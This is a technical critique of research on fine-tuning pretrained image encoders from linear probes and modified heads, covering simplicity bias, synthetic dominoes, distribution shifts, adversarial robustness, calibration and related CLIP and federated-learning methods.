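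Fine-tuning after probing raises random-digit accuracy by five points when the digit matches the label in 95% of training images, but lowers it by half a point at 99% and by 1.5 points at 100%. The number of counterexamples probably explains the reversal. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the digit is wrong in about 2,500 of them at 95%, 500 at 99% and none at 100%. On an image with the wrong digit, the network can lower its loss only by making better use of the photograph. Without such images, nothing in the data penalizes further reliance on the digit. Both drops in accuracy are small, however, and Trivedi and colleagues do not report how much the runs varied.

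They interpret the improvement at 95% as a sign that a moderate change to the encoder can reduce simplicity bias, but the gap does not support this. It grows from 12.5 points after probing to 13.7 after LP-FT, so the network seems to have become better at recognising photographs without becoming less reliant on the digit. The gap also grows from 15.2 to 16.7 at 99% and from 18.1 to 20.5 at 100%.

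LP-FT also does worse with matched digits at 99% than at 95%, even though the digit is more reliable. Fine-tuning may have changed the model less at 99%. On the CIFAR-10 dominoes with matched digits, it removed almost two thirds of the probe's errors at 95% but less than a fifth at 99%. Trivedi and colleagues chose their settings by grid search, so a different learning rate could also explain the drop.

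### Results with modified heads

Trivedi and colleagues report that fine-tuning from a modified head improved random-digit OOD accuracy by at least two points over LP-FT and by more than twenty over plain fine-tuning. They give these results only in a bar chart. The table lists the values printed on the bars, with the gap between matched and random accuracy in brackets.

| Starting head | 95% | 99% | 100% |
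|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% (13.7) | 78.1% (16.7) | 75.5% (20.5) |
| UDP | 86.0% (12.8) | 80.3% (15.4) | 78.3% (17.8) |
| VAT | 86.1% (12.6) | 79.2% (15.6) | 76.1% (19.3) |
| Soup | 86.7% (12.2) | 82.9% (11.8) | 82.4% (12.4) |

The claim of two points holds for the soup and roughly for UDP, but not for VAT, which gained 1.9, 1.1 and 0.6 points. The comparison with plain fine-tuning holds for every head. (The chart gives fine-tuning 55.2% at 99%, where the table in the same paper gives 36.3%. The modified heads are more than twenty points ahead of either figure.)

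The soup stands out because its gap stays near 12 points no matter how often the digit matched in training. VAT gains less as counterexamples become rarer, which fits the earlier analysis of margins.

These gains are small compared with the benefit of probing at all. At 100%, LP-FT scores 48 points higher than fine-tuning, and the best modified head adds another seven. The modified heads had little left to gain because the ordinary probe already relied mostly on the photograph.

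The gains are harder to interpret because two details are missing. The chart shows the modified heads only after fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether each probe was better from the start or the advantage emerged later. Trivedi and colleagues also do not say which data they used to choose the perturbation budgets and soup sizes for the dominoes. Validation data with matched digits would have favoured the wrong head. At 100%, fine-tuning from the ordinary head gave 98.7% accuracy on matched CIFAR-10 dominoes, against 96.9% from the soup, but the soup did better with random digits. If they instead used random digits to choose the settings, the gains depend on information that an engineer with an unknown shortcut would not have.

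### When the digit always matches

At 100%, the digit 2 appears with every bird and with no other class. The digit predicts the label as well as the photograph does, so no method can learn from these images that the photograph is the right feature. Yet the soup gains most at this level, so its bias toward photographs must come from something other than these images.

The pretrained encoder is the most likely source. It learned its features from ImageNet photographs, so probably many of them respond to animals and vehicles and few respond to digit shapes. A method that spreads the head's weight over more features would move weight from the digit to the photograph. This helps because Trivedi and colleagues chose the photograph to determine the label. If the digit had been the core feature, the same shift would have counted as a loss, as with the ravens and owls.

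The soup's other results fit this explanation. At 100%, it raised random-digit accuracy by seven points but lowered matched accuracy by one, as expected if the head relied less on the digit. A general improvement in recognising photographs would more likely have raised both.

An easy control would be to score the same networks on the digit instead of the photograph. If a modified head loses about as much on the digit test as it gains on the photograph test, it has only swapped one feature for another. Repeating the experiment with an encoder pretrained on handwriting would be more informative. A method that avoids simple features should still favour photographs, while one that favours whatever the encoder represents best should now favour digits. Ordinary heads with stronger weight decay or a lower learning rate would also be useful controls.

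### How realistic is a digit?

An MNIST digit is an unusually easy shortcut because it is white on black, always in the same half of the image, and never overlaps the object. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that networks prioritized MNIST digits over CIFAR-10 photographs regardless of how well the digit predicted the label, and used the photograph only when the digit was not enough. They prioritized simple patches over both. A pasture behind a cow is probably harder to learn than a digit, and its texture and colour mix with the animal's in the same features.

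Plain fine-tuning should therefore rely less on a real background than on a digit, so the 71-point gap probably overstates the usual danger. But tests with digits may understate the danger for a linear head. An encoder pretrained on photographs represents backgrounds well, so an ordinary probe could rely on them more than it relied on digits.

The domino results also do not show whether fine-tuning destroys the photograph features or only stops using them. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) found some evidence that training on similar images can destroy features. When the digits were enough to fit the training set perfectly, the network effectively lost its other features, and longer training did not improve OOD accuracy. That network started from random weights, and pretrained features may last longer. A balanced refit after fine-tuning would show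 how much of them remains.

### Feature strength in language models

A 2026 study of language models extended this kind of test to many pairs of features. It used 37 two-valued properties of a passage, such as Spanish or English, code or prose, confident or hedged, and truthful or false. In one case, the training set contained only Spanish code, labelled X, and English prose, labelled Y. The researchers then tested the classifier on Spanish prose and English code to see whether it had learned the language or the kind of text. They could build 663 pairs and trained on each in both directions, for 1,326 contests. A language model wrote most of the passages, and another checked that each had the intended properties.

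The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B. The researchers compared full fine-tuning with two linear probes on the frozen model. They fitted one probe to the features averaged over the whole passage and the other to the features at the last position of a prompt, just before the model answers.

For each contest they took the log-odds that the classifier gave to the answer implied by the first feature, and averaged it over the two kinds of test passage. Suppose the odds in favour of language are 20 to 1 on Spanish prose and 7 to 1 on English code. The logarithms are 3.0 and 1.9, so language wins by about 2.5. The researchers then gave each feature a single number, its strength $s$, so that the differences fit all the contests as closely as possible:

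$$\text{margin of } A \text{ over } B \approx s_A - s_B$$

The features can be rated like chess players in the Elo system, so if language beats code by 5 and code beats hedging by 3, language should beat hedging by 8. When the researchers predicted the winner of each pair from the other pairs, they were right in 96.5% of cases for probing and 92.4% for fine-tuning.

For the passage-averaged probe, strength is close to a measure of size. Let $u$ be the average difference in features between Spanish and English passages, and $v$ the difference between code and prose. The two training classes then differ by $u + v$, and a strongly regularised probe has weights roughly in that direction. Spanish prose lies at $(u - v)/2$ from the midpoint, so its score is

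$$\tfrac{1}{2}(u - v)\cdot(u + v) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert v\rVert^2\right)$$

As in the cow example, the probe classifies by whichever feature changes the encoder's output more, whether that feature is simple or complex. This may also explain why an ordinary probe on the dominoes was right 77.0% of the time when the digits were random, even though the digit had always matched in training. An encoder built for photographs probably changes its output more when the object changes than when the digit does.

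Fine-tuning produced a different order. Across the 37 features, the rank correlation between the two sets of strengths was 0.63, and the correlation between the margins of individual contests was 0.52. The researchers call this agreement weak, though 0.63 is moderate. The largest disagreements involved planted marks, such as one unusual word inserted in the passage. These marks barely change the averaged features, but fine-tuning relied on many of them far more than such small changes would suggest.

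Some of the disagreement comes from where the probe reads its features. In three other models, feature rankings from last-position probes had correlations of 0.86 to 0.89 with the ranking from fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 0.65 to 0.71 for passage-averaged probes. The last-position correlations are the better guide to LP-FT, because there the same head reads the same features in both stages.

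AI systems wrote much of the study's code, and nobody reviewed it in detail. The researchers think it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong, but they estimate around an 80% chance that the overall story is right.

### Does the probe's preference carry through?

If fine-tuning favors features in its own order, a head that starts with the right balance could lose it. A spurious feature could also be too weak to affect any probe, ordinary or modified, and still become important once the encoder trains. On the dominoes at 100%, the digit produces a gap of 18 points for the probe and 71 for fine-tuning from a random head, which shows the danger. The gap is only 20.5 points for fine-tuning from the probe, so starting there gives partial protection. When the encoder changes little enough, the fine-tuned model relies on features mostly as the probe did.

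The language-model study did not test this, because it never fine-tuned from a probe. A direct test would fine-tune from ordinary and modified heads at several learning rates and measure feature strengths before and after. If the strengths moved towards the order that fine-tuning produces by itself as the learning rate rose, a better probe would be useful only on tasks that need little change to the encoder.

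Adding counterexamples to the training data is a more direct way to fix a known shortcut. The researchers added passages in which the two features disagreed and labelled them by the weaker feature. For both probing and fine-tuning, the effect depended on the number of these passages, not on their share of the data. If this also holds for images, the 500 mismatched dominoes at 99% would be about as useful in a dataset ten times as large.

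Counterexamples of only one kind were less reliable. When the researchers added a whole group, such as Spanish prose labelled as prose, and tested on English code, the classifier followed the intended feature in 69% of pairs. It consistently failed when the spurious feature was stronger by more than about 12.7. Most failures involved behaviours such as lying, which are among the weakest features and among those that developers of monitoring systems most want to detect.

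## Tests on natural distribution shifts

The dominoes experiment shows that a modified head can reduce a network's reliance on a planted digit. Trivedi and colleagues tested modified heads on three image tasks in which the photographs or drawings change in ways nobody designed. The heads raised OOD accuracy by about two points on one task and by almost nothing on the other two. Kumar and colleagues had already matched or beaten those scores on all three tasks with ordinary LP-FT.

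### The three tasks

The three tasks are CIFAR-10, DomainNet and Living-17. The OOD tests for CIFAR-10 are STL-10 and CIFAR-10.1. In DomainNet the shift is from sketches to other styles, and in Living-17 it is to new species. The encoder for CIFAR-10 and Living-17 is the ResNet-50 pretrained with MoCo-V2, and the encoder for DomainNet is CLIP's ResNet-50.

None of these shifts involves a known shortcut whose correlation with the label reverses. A head might do better on them because it relies less on simple features or because it has overfitted less, and OOD accuracy alone does not distinguish these explanations.

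Trivedi and colleagues also tested the networks on two sets of corrupted images. The first has 15 common corruptions, such as noise and blur, and the second has ten that look different from those. For DomainNet, an appendix table gives the same numbers under the headings "Sketch-C" and "Real-C", so the second column probably refers to corrupted photographs.

In the table, UDP, VAT and soup each refer to fine-tuning that starts from that kind of head. The change in OOD accuracy is relative to ordinary LP-FT and was calculated before rounding.

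| Task | Method | ID | OOD | Change in OOD | Corruptions, first set | Corruptions, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Linear probing | 91.4% | 81.9% | | 69.1% | 65.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuning | 95.4% | 87.5% | | 74.3% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LP-FT | 94.4% | 86.8% | | 69.2% | 67.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | UDP | 94.4% | 88.5% | +1.7 | 70.3% | 69.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | VAT | 96.1% | 89.0% | +2.2 | 74.4% | 73.2% |
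| CIFAR-10 | Soup | 94.7% | 88.9% | +2.1 | 70.3% | 69.3% |
| DomainNet | Linear probing | 89.1% | 80.1% | | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| DomainNet | Fine-tuning | 76.1% | 45.2% | | 51.9% | 27.4% |
| DomainNet | LP-FT | 89.9% | 79.9% | | 63.4% | 59.8% |
| DomainNet | UDP | 90.3% | 79.7% | −0.3 | 64.1% | 61.8% |
| DomainNet | VAT | 90.5% | 80.1% | +0.2 | 64.7% | 61.3% |
| DomainNet | Soup | 90.5% | 80.1% | +0.2 | 63.9% | 60.9% |
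| Living-17 | Linear probing | 95.2% | 81.2% | | 70.1% | 73.8% |
| Living-17 | Fine-tuning | 95.2% | 71.7% | | 70.1% | 71.6% |
| Living-17 | LP-FT | 96.4% | 82.6% | | 74.3% | 76.7% |
| Living-17 | UDP | 96.4% | 82.7% | 0.0 | 74.5% | 76.8% |
| Living-17 | VAT | 96.5% | 82.5% | −0.1 | 74.3% | 76.5% |
| Living-17 | Soup | 96.1% | 81.6% | −1.0 | 74.6% | 76.8% |

On CIFAR-10, all three modified heads improved OOD performance over ordinary LP-FT. However, ordinary LP-FT did slightly worse OOD than plain fine-tuning, so part of the gain only closes that gap, and the improvement over plain fine-tuning is at most 1.5 points.

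VAT also raised ID accuracy by 1.7 points, which makes its OOD gain harder to interpret, because a generally better network usually does better on shifted data too. Kumar and colleagues addressed this by comparing networks at equal ID accuracy. When fine-tuning and LP-FT both had 97.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning scored 81.8% on STL-10 and LP-FT scored 90.2%. Trivedi and colleagues do not report such a comparison. UDP and the soup barely changed ID accuracy, so their OOD gains are less likely to come from a generally better network.

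On DomainNet, the best modified heads only restored OOD accuracy to that of an ordinary probe on the frozen encoder. Fine-tuning still raised ID accuracy by 1.4 points and improved results on corrupted sketches. All three modified heads also improved accuracy on the second set of corrupted images by one to two points over ordinary LP-FT.

On Living-17, UDP and VAT made no real difference, and the soup lowered OOD accuracy.

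### Attacks, calibration and anomalies

Trivedi and colleagues wanted adapted networks to be safe as well as accurate, so they measured three other properties. The first is accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack. The second is calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy. The third is how well the network separates normal images from anomalies such as textures, house numbers and random noise. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal image.

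| Task | Measure | Fine-tuning | LP-FT | UDP | VAT | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under attack | 2.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | OOD calibration error | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC for anomalies | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| DomainNet | Accuracy under attack | 41.6% | 19.3% | 17.8% | 19.4% | 19.5% |
| DomainNet | AUROC for anomalies | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
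| Living-17 | Accuracy under attack | 15.6% | 21.4% | 21.6% | 22.2% | 18.6% |
| Living-17 | OOD calibration error | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Living-17 | AUROC for anomalies | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

No modified head gave useful protection against adversarial attack. The largest gain was 0.9 points, from VAT on Living-17, and the soup lost 2.8 points on the same dataset. This is not surprising, because VAT and UDP perturb the encoder's output during probing, while the attack perturbs pixels and can exploit the whole encoder.

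The largest effect in the study was the improvement in anomaly detection on CIFAR-10. Before fine-tuning, the ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.90 for UDP, 0.72 for VAT and 0.89 for the soup. The improvement also remained after fine-tuning on the task where the encoder changed most. Lower confidence probably doesn't fully explain it, because AUROC depends only on the order of the anomaly scores, and making every prediction less confident changes that order only partly. Plain fine-tuning still did better than any modified head, with a perfect score.

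The table leaves out calibration on DomainNet because the published figures conflict. In the main results, the OOD calibration error rises from 0.11 with ordinary LP-FT to 0.20 with VAT, which looks like serious harm. In the appendix, the error is 0.20 with both. The appendix gives 0.11 as the error on corrupted sketches, so someone probably copied it into the wrong column. The figure for plain fine-tuning has the same problem. The results for UDP and the soup can't be checked because the appendix does not repeat them.

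### A stronger ordinary baseline

The gains on CIFAR-10 look less impressive beside the results of Kumar and colleagues. They report that LP-FT from an ordinary probe reached 90.7% on STL-10 and 93.5% on CIFAR-10.1, while Trivedi and colleagues report 87.8% and 85.8% for the same method. Both groups used the same kind of encoder and fine-tuned it for 20 epochs.

| Method on CIFAR-10 | ID, Kumar et al. | ID, Trivedi et al. | Average OOD, Kumar et al. | Average OOD, Trivedi et al. |
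|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 91.8% | 91.4% | 83.9% | 81.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 97.3% | 95.4% | 87.4% | 87.5% |
| LP-FT | 97.5% | 94.4% | 92.1% | 86.8% |
| LP-FT from the best modified head | – | 96.1% | – | 89.0% |

The two groups report nearly the same OOD accuracy for plain fine-tuning, but their results differ by two points for linear probing and by more than five points for LP-FT. The best modified head closes less than half of the LP-FT gap.

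Their protocols differ. Kumar and colleagues fitted the probe by logistic regression with a penalty on the squared weights, and chose the penalty strength by ID validation accuracy. They then tried six learning rates for fine-tuning, lowered the rate along a cosine curve during each run, and kept the network from the epoch with the best ID validation accuracy. Trivedi and colleagues also searched over learning rates, but trained the probe for a fixed 200 epochs.

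Any of these differences could matter, but the ID scores are a reason to check the second stage of Trivedi and colleagues' training first. Fine-tuning from the probe raised ID accuracy by almost six points in Kumar and colleagues' runs, to above that of plain fine-tuning. In Trivedi and colleagues' runs, it raised ID accuracy by three points and left it below plain fine-tuning. Their second stage may have been less well tuned, for example because the learning rate was too low. Batch normalisation could also be the cause, if those layers were in training mode.

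If the baseline was poorly tuned, a modified head may have helped by compensating for a problem that better settings would remove. Fine-tuning from modified heads with Kumar and colleagues' protocol would test this. Modified heads might still improve accuracy there, but the protocol already reaches 97.5% ID and 92.1% OOD, which leaves less room for improvement.

On DomainNet, Kumar and colleagues' ordinary LP-FT scored 80.7% OOD, compared with 80.1% for the best modified heads. On Living-17, it scored 82.6%, the same as ordinary LP-FT in the later study and within 0.1 points of UDP. So no modified head clearly beat Kumar and colleagues' ordinary LP-FT on any of the three tasks.

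Plain fine-tuning also did worse on these two tasks in the later study. On DomainNet it scored 76.1% ID and 45.2% OOD, compared with 84.5% and 55.5% in Kumar and colleagues' study. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model learned shortcuts, because its ID score was low despite high training accuracy. The choice of settings was probably at least partly responsible, since Kumar and colleagues got higher scores with plain fine-tuning.

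Comparing all heads at the same learning rates could understate how well the modified ones can perform, because a head that differs in size or remaining error may need a different rate.

### How much the scores vary

Trivedi and colleagues do not report how much their three runs varied. Kumar and colleagues also used three runs, and they give 90% confidence intervals for their averages. For the OOD accuracy of LP-FT, these are ±0.3 points on STL-10, ±0.1 on CIFAR-10.1, ±0.9 on DomainNet and ±0.3 on Living-17. The interval for a difference between two such averages is about 1.4 times as wide.

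If the later runs varied by similar amounts, the gains of about two points on CIFAR-10 are too large to be due to chance, and so is the soup's loss of one point on Living-17. All the OOD differences on DomainNet are well within that variation, as are those for UDP and VAT on Living-17. The variation could be larger in the later study, since it depends on the settings. Kumar and colleagues' interval for plain fine-tuning on DomainNet is ±2.2 points.

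Averages over test sets can hide differences as well. Kumar and colleagues give separate scores for the three DomainNet test sets:

| Method | Photographs | Paintings | Clip art |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 55.3% | 50.3% | 60.9% |
| Linear probing | 87.2% | 74.5% | 77.3% |
| LP-FT | 86.8% | 75.9% | 79.5% |

LP-FT improved on the frozen probe for paintings and clip art but not for photographs. A modified head could also help with one style and hurt with another, but Trivedi and colleagues report only the average over the three styles, which would not show this.

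### A second encoder

The CIFAR-10 gains nearly vanished with the larger ResNet-101 encoder. Trivedi and colleagues tried ten settings of the soup, UDP and VAT. Five raised OOD accuracy after fine-tuning and five lowered it, with changes ranging from −0.9 to about +0.4 points.

VAT's other gains with the ResNet-50, 1.7 points in ID accuracy and about five points in accuracy on corrupted images, did not recur with the ResNet-101 either. At every strength of VAT, the ResNet-101's ID accuracy stayed within 0.1 points of ordinary LP-FT, and its accuracy on corrupted images stayed within 0.3 points.

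The column headings in this results table seem to be wrong. The last column, headed CKA, has 0.07 for the frozen encoder, which by definition should have a CKA of 1 with itself. The column for accuracy under attack has 71% for the linear probe, but the ResNet-50 probe scored 0.03%. The numbers make more sense if the second and third columns are separate scores for STL-10 and CIFAR-10.1 and the later headings are shifted. In that case, the scores headed "OOD", such as 93.9% for ordinary LP-FT, cover only one of the two datasets. Averaging the second and third columns gives the same conclusions, with a best gain of 0.4 points and five settings below the baseline.

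On that reading, ordinary LP-FT averages 92.9% OOD with the ResNet-101, close to the 92.1% that Kumar and colleagues got with the smaller encoder. Modified heads added two points when the baseline was 86.8% and at most 0.4 when it was 92.9%. This pattern is consistent with the gains depending on a weak baseline but does not prove it, because the encoders also differ.

### Modified heads and image augmentation

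Randomly changing the training images is a much more common way to improve robustness. Trivedi and colleagues compared VAT on DomainNet with three such methods: RandAugment, AugMix (which blends several altered copies of an image), and AutoAugment (which applies combinations of changes found by an earlier search). The table gives OOD accuracy. The first column of results is for augmentation applied to the probe while the encoder stays frozen, and the other two are for augmentation during fine-tuning.

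| Augmentation | Frozen encoder | LP-FT, ordinary head | LP-FT, VAT head |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1% | 79.9% | 80.1% |
| AugMix | 80.0% | 80.8% | 80.2% |
| AutoAugment | 80.6% | 80.3% | 80.5% |
| RandAugment | 80.9% | 81.0% | 80.6% |

Starting from a VAT head lowered accuracy with AugMix and RandAugment and raised it slightly with AutoAugment. It also lowered ID accuracy in all three cases. Most of these differences are small enough to be noise, but they give no reason to add VAT to a training run that already uses augmentation.

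The results on corrupted sketches are clearer. Augmentation during fine-tuning raised accuracy by 2.3 to 3.6 points over ordinary LP-FT, compared with 1.2 points for the VAT head. Augmentation also raised accuracy under attack from 19.3% to between 23.5% and 26.0%, compared with 19.4% for the VAT head.

A probe fitted to RandAugment images scored 80.9% without any fine-tuning, higher than any of the modified heads scored after fine-tuning. It is also a modified probe in a sense, because the augmentation changes how the head is fitted, but Trivedi and colleagues do not report fine-tuning from it. This probe is worth comparing with VAT, UDP or a soup in any future tests of those methods.

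### What the study claims

Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary LP-FT is hard to beat on Living-17 and that the benefits on DomainNet are slight. They reply that their central claim is that adaptation should limit both feature distortion and simplicity bias, and they regard VAT, UDP and soups as convenient first attempts at this goal. They expect better ways of countering simplicity bias to give larger gains.

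This is a reasonable defence of the research direction, since weak results from three simple methods don't show that simplicity bias is unimportant. But it also means that the natural shifts provide little support for the claim. An experiment that supported it would have to show that a method reduced reliance on simple features and that OOD accuracy rose as a result. The domino results include evidence of reduced reliance, but nobody measured reliance in the three natural tasks.

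They do offer one indirect argument. CKA after fine-tuning was about the same for modified and ordinary heads, so they conclude that less distortion cannot be the only source of any extra benefit. That rules out one explanation but leaves several others, including lower confidence, stronger regularisation and a poorly tuned baseline.

### Other ways to protect the encoder

LP-FT limits distortion by starting from a good head, but other methods limit it more directly. Kumar and colleagues tried three of them on Living-17. One trains the head at ten times the encoder's learning rate, so that the head adapts before the features change much. Another penalises the distance between the encoder's weights and their pretrained values. The third, side-tuning, freezes the encoder, trains a second network and adds that network's output to the encoder's features.

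| Method on Living-17 | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 97.1% | 77.7% |
| Penalty on changes to the weights | 97.1% | 80.0% |
| Faster learning in the head | 97.2% | 80.4% |
| Side-tuning | 95.5% | 81.0% |
| Linear probing | 96.5% | 82.2% |
| LP-FT | 97.8% | 82.6% |

All three did better OOD than fine-tuning, but LP-FT beat them on both measures. The penalty was tuned most thoroughly, with 30 combinations of settings compared with six for LP-FT.

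Newer methods mostly address CLIP models, which can classify images without labelled examples. CLIP's text encoder turns a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" into a vector, and the vectors for all the classes form a linear head, known as a zero-shot classifier. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) compares recent methods for fine-tuning such a model on ImageNet. The four out-of-distribution (OOD) tests are a re-collected version of ImageNet, a set of artworks and other renditions, a set of sketches, and a set of photographs that were difficult for earlier networks. Most of the scores for existing methods come from earlier papers.

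| Method | What it does | ImageNet | Average of four shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | No training on ImageNet | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the image encoder and head | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| FLYP | Continues CLIP's original training, with class names as captions | 82.6% | 60.6% |
| CAR-FT | Preserves the model's recognition of context | 81.9% | 62.5% |
| CaRot | Adds to FLYP a running average of the model as a teacher | 83.1% | 63.7% |
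| WiSE-FT | Averages the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models | 81.7% | 64.4% |
| StarFT | Adds to FLYP prompts that mention spurious features | 82.9% | 64.4% |
| Penalty on feature changes | Keeps each image's features near their old values | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| SAE-FT | Discourages the use of new features | 82.9% | 64.6% |

The comparison does not include LP-FT. Kumar and colleagues tested it on the same four shifts with a CLIP model of the same size, and their reported averages imply a score of about 60.6%, with 81.7% on ImageNet. That would place LP-FT well below WiSE-FT and the simple penalty. However, their plain fine-tuning averaged 48% on these shifts, eleven points below the figure in the table, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

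The starting head probably explains much of that difference. Kumar and colleagues started fine-tuning from a random head, while the approach that Morelli and colleagues describe starts from the zero-shot classifier. When label and background are correlated in the training images, a head made from text has an advantage over a probe because it is not trained on those images and cannot learn the correlation. It can still reflect correlations in the captions that CLIP was trained on. Kumar and colleagues mention the zero-shot classifier as another possible starting point for fine-tuning, and for a CLIP model it is an obvious alternative to a modified probe.

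The penalty on feature changes is the simplest method in the table after plain fine-tuning. If $r_0$ is an image's feature vector in the original encoder and $r$ its vector in the encoder being trained, the loss is

$$L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\, \lVert r - r_0 \rVert^2$$

This penalty targets feature distortion directly and recovers nearly all the robustness of the best method. The CKA between the original and fine-tuned encoders rounds to 1.00 with the penalty, compared with 0.40 for plain fine-tuning. ImageNet accuracy is still 1.5 points higher, so keeping the features almost fixed did not prevent the network from learning the task.

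SAE-FT also controls which features change. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each feature vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions correspond to something recognisable, such as a ladder or red paint. A penalty discourages the encoder from activating directions that were inactive for the same image before fine-tuning, but lets it strengthen or weaken the active ones. The model might then learn to tell a fire engine from a pickup truck by giving more weight to the ladder and less to the paint.

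SAE-FT would not prevent a model from relying on the background. If the original encoder already represents the grass behind a cow, strengthening that direction does not incur the penalty for adding a feature. The method therefore limits distortion but does not address simplicity bias. Its lead of 0.1 points over the plain penalty is no larger than the variation between its runs. Morelli and colleagues call the gain marginal and present interpretability and finer control as the method's main advantages.

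Staying close to the pretrained encoder is less useful when that encoder suits the task poorly. On iWildCam's wildlife photographs, the zero-shot model scored only 11.0 in OOD F1 (which combines precision and recall, with 100 being perfect). Plain fine-tuning scored 35.6, the penalty on feature changes 34.7, and SAE-FT 38.1 (standard deviation 1.6). On satellite images, where the zero-shot model was also weak, both the penalty and SAE-FT raised worst-group accuracy from 40.2% to 42.8%.

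### Federated learning and language

Ordinary LP-FT has done well in federated learning, where several clients, such as hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data. Each client can then fine-tune the shared model on its own data, but this may make the model worse on the other clients' data. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chen, Ghoukasian and colleagues, 2025) compared LP-FT with plain fine-tuning and four other methods. The table gives each client's average accuracy on the other clients' test data.

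| Dataset | How clients differ | Fine-tuning | Best of the four others | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C | Type of corruption | 44.2% | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| CIFAR100-C | Type of corruption | 14.5% | 20.7% | 25.4% |
| Digit5 | Source of the digits | 67.9% | 81.4% | 82.8% |
| DomainNet | Style of image | 42.5% | 56.1% | 57.5% |
| CheXpert | Spurious correlation | 76.3% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| CelebA | Spurious correlation | 73.8% | 81.1% | 83.3% |

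LP-FT matched or beat every other method on all six datasets. The closest method was usually one that penalizes changes to the weights. Results were more even on the clients' own data, where LP-FT came first on three of the six datasets.

CelebA is the most relevant dataset for studying shortcuts because its clients have different spurious correlations. The lowest accuracy for any client rose from 53.5% with fine-tuning to 71.9% with LP-FT, so even an ordinary probe can help when correlations vary. The improvement on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, was only about one point.

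Chen and colleagues tested whether LP-FT does well on other clients' data only because it fits each client's own data less closely. On Digit5, they held the training loss at fixed levels by reversing the gradient steps whenever the loss fell below the chosen level, until it rose again. LP-FT still had higher accuracy on the other clients' data at the same loss. A similar control would be useful for modified heads, which often leave more training error than ordinary ones.

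These results apply only partly to ordinary adaptation. In federated learning, the shared model's head has already been trained on all the clients' data, so plain fine-tuning does not start from a random head. The encoder has also already been trained on the task.

Tomihari and Sato's results for ordinary LP-FT were more mixed on language tasks. Chen and colleagues cite the work on modified probes but leave those probes out of their main comparison, and Morelli and colleagues include neither LP-FT nor a modified probe.

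Addepalli and colleagues improved performance on DomainBed, which provides some evidence for modified heads from outside the original study. However, they used a different kind of head and froze it while the encoder adapted, so their results do not show whether a modified head helps once ordinary LP-FT is well tuned.
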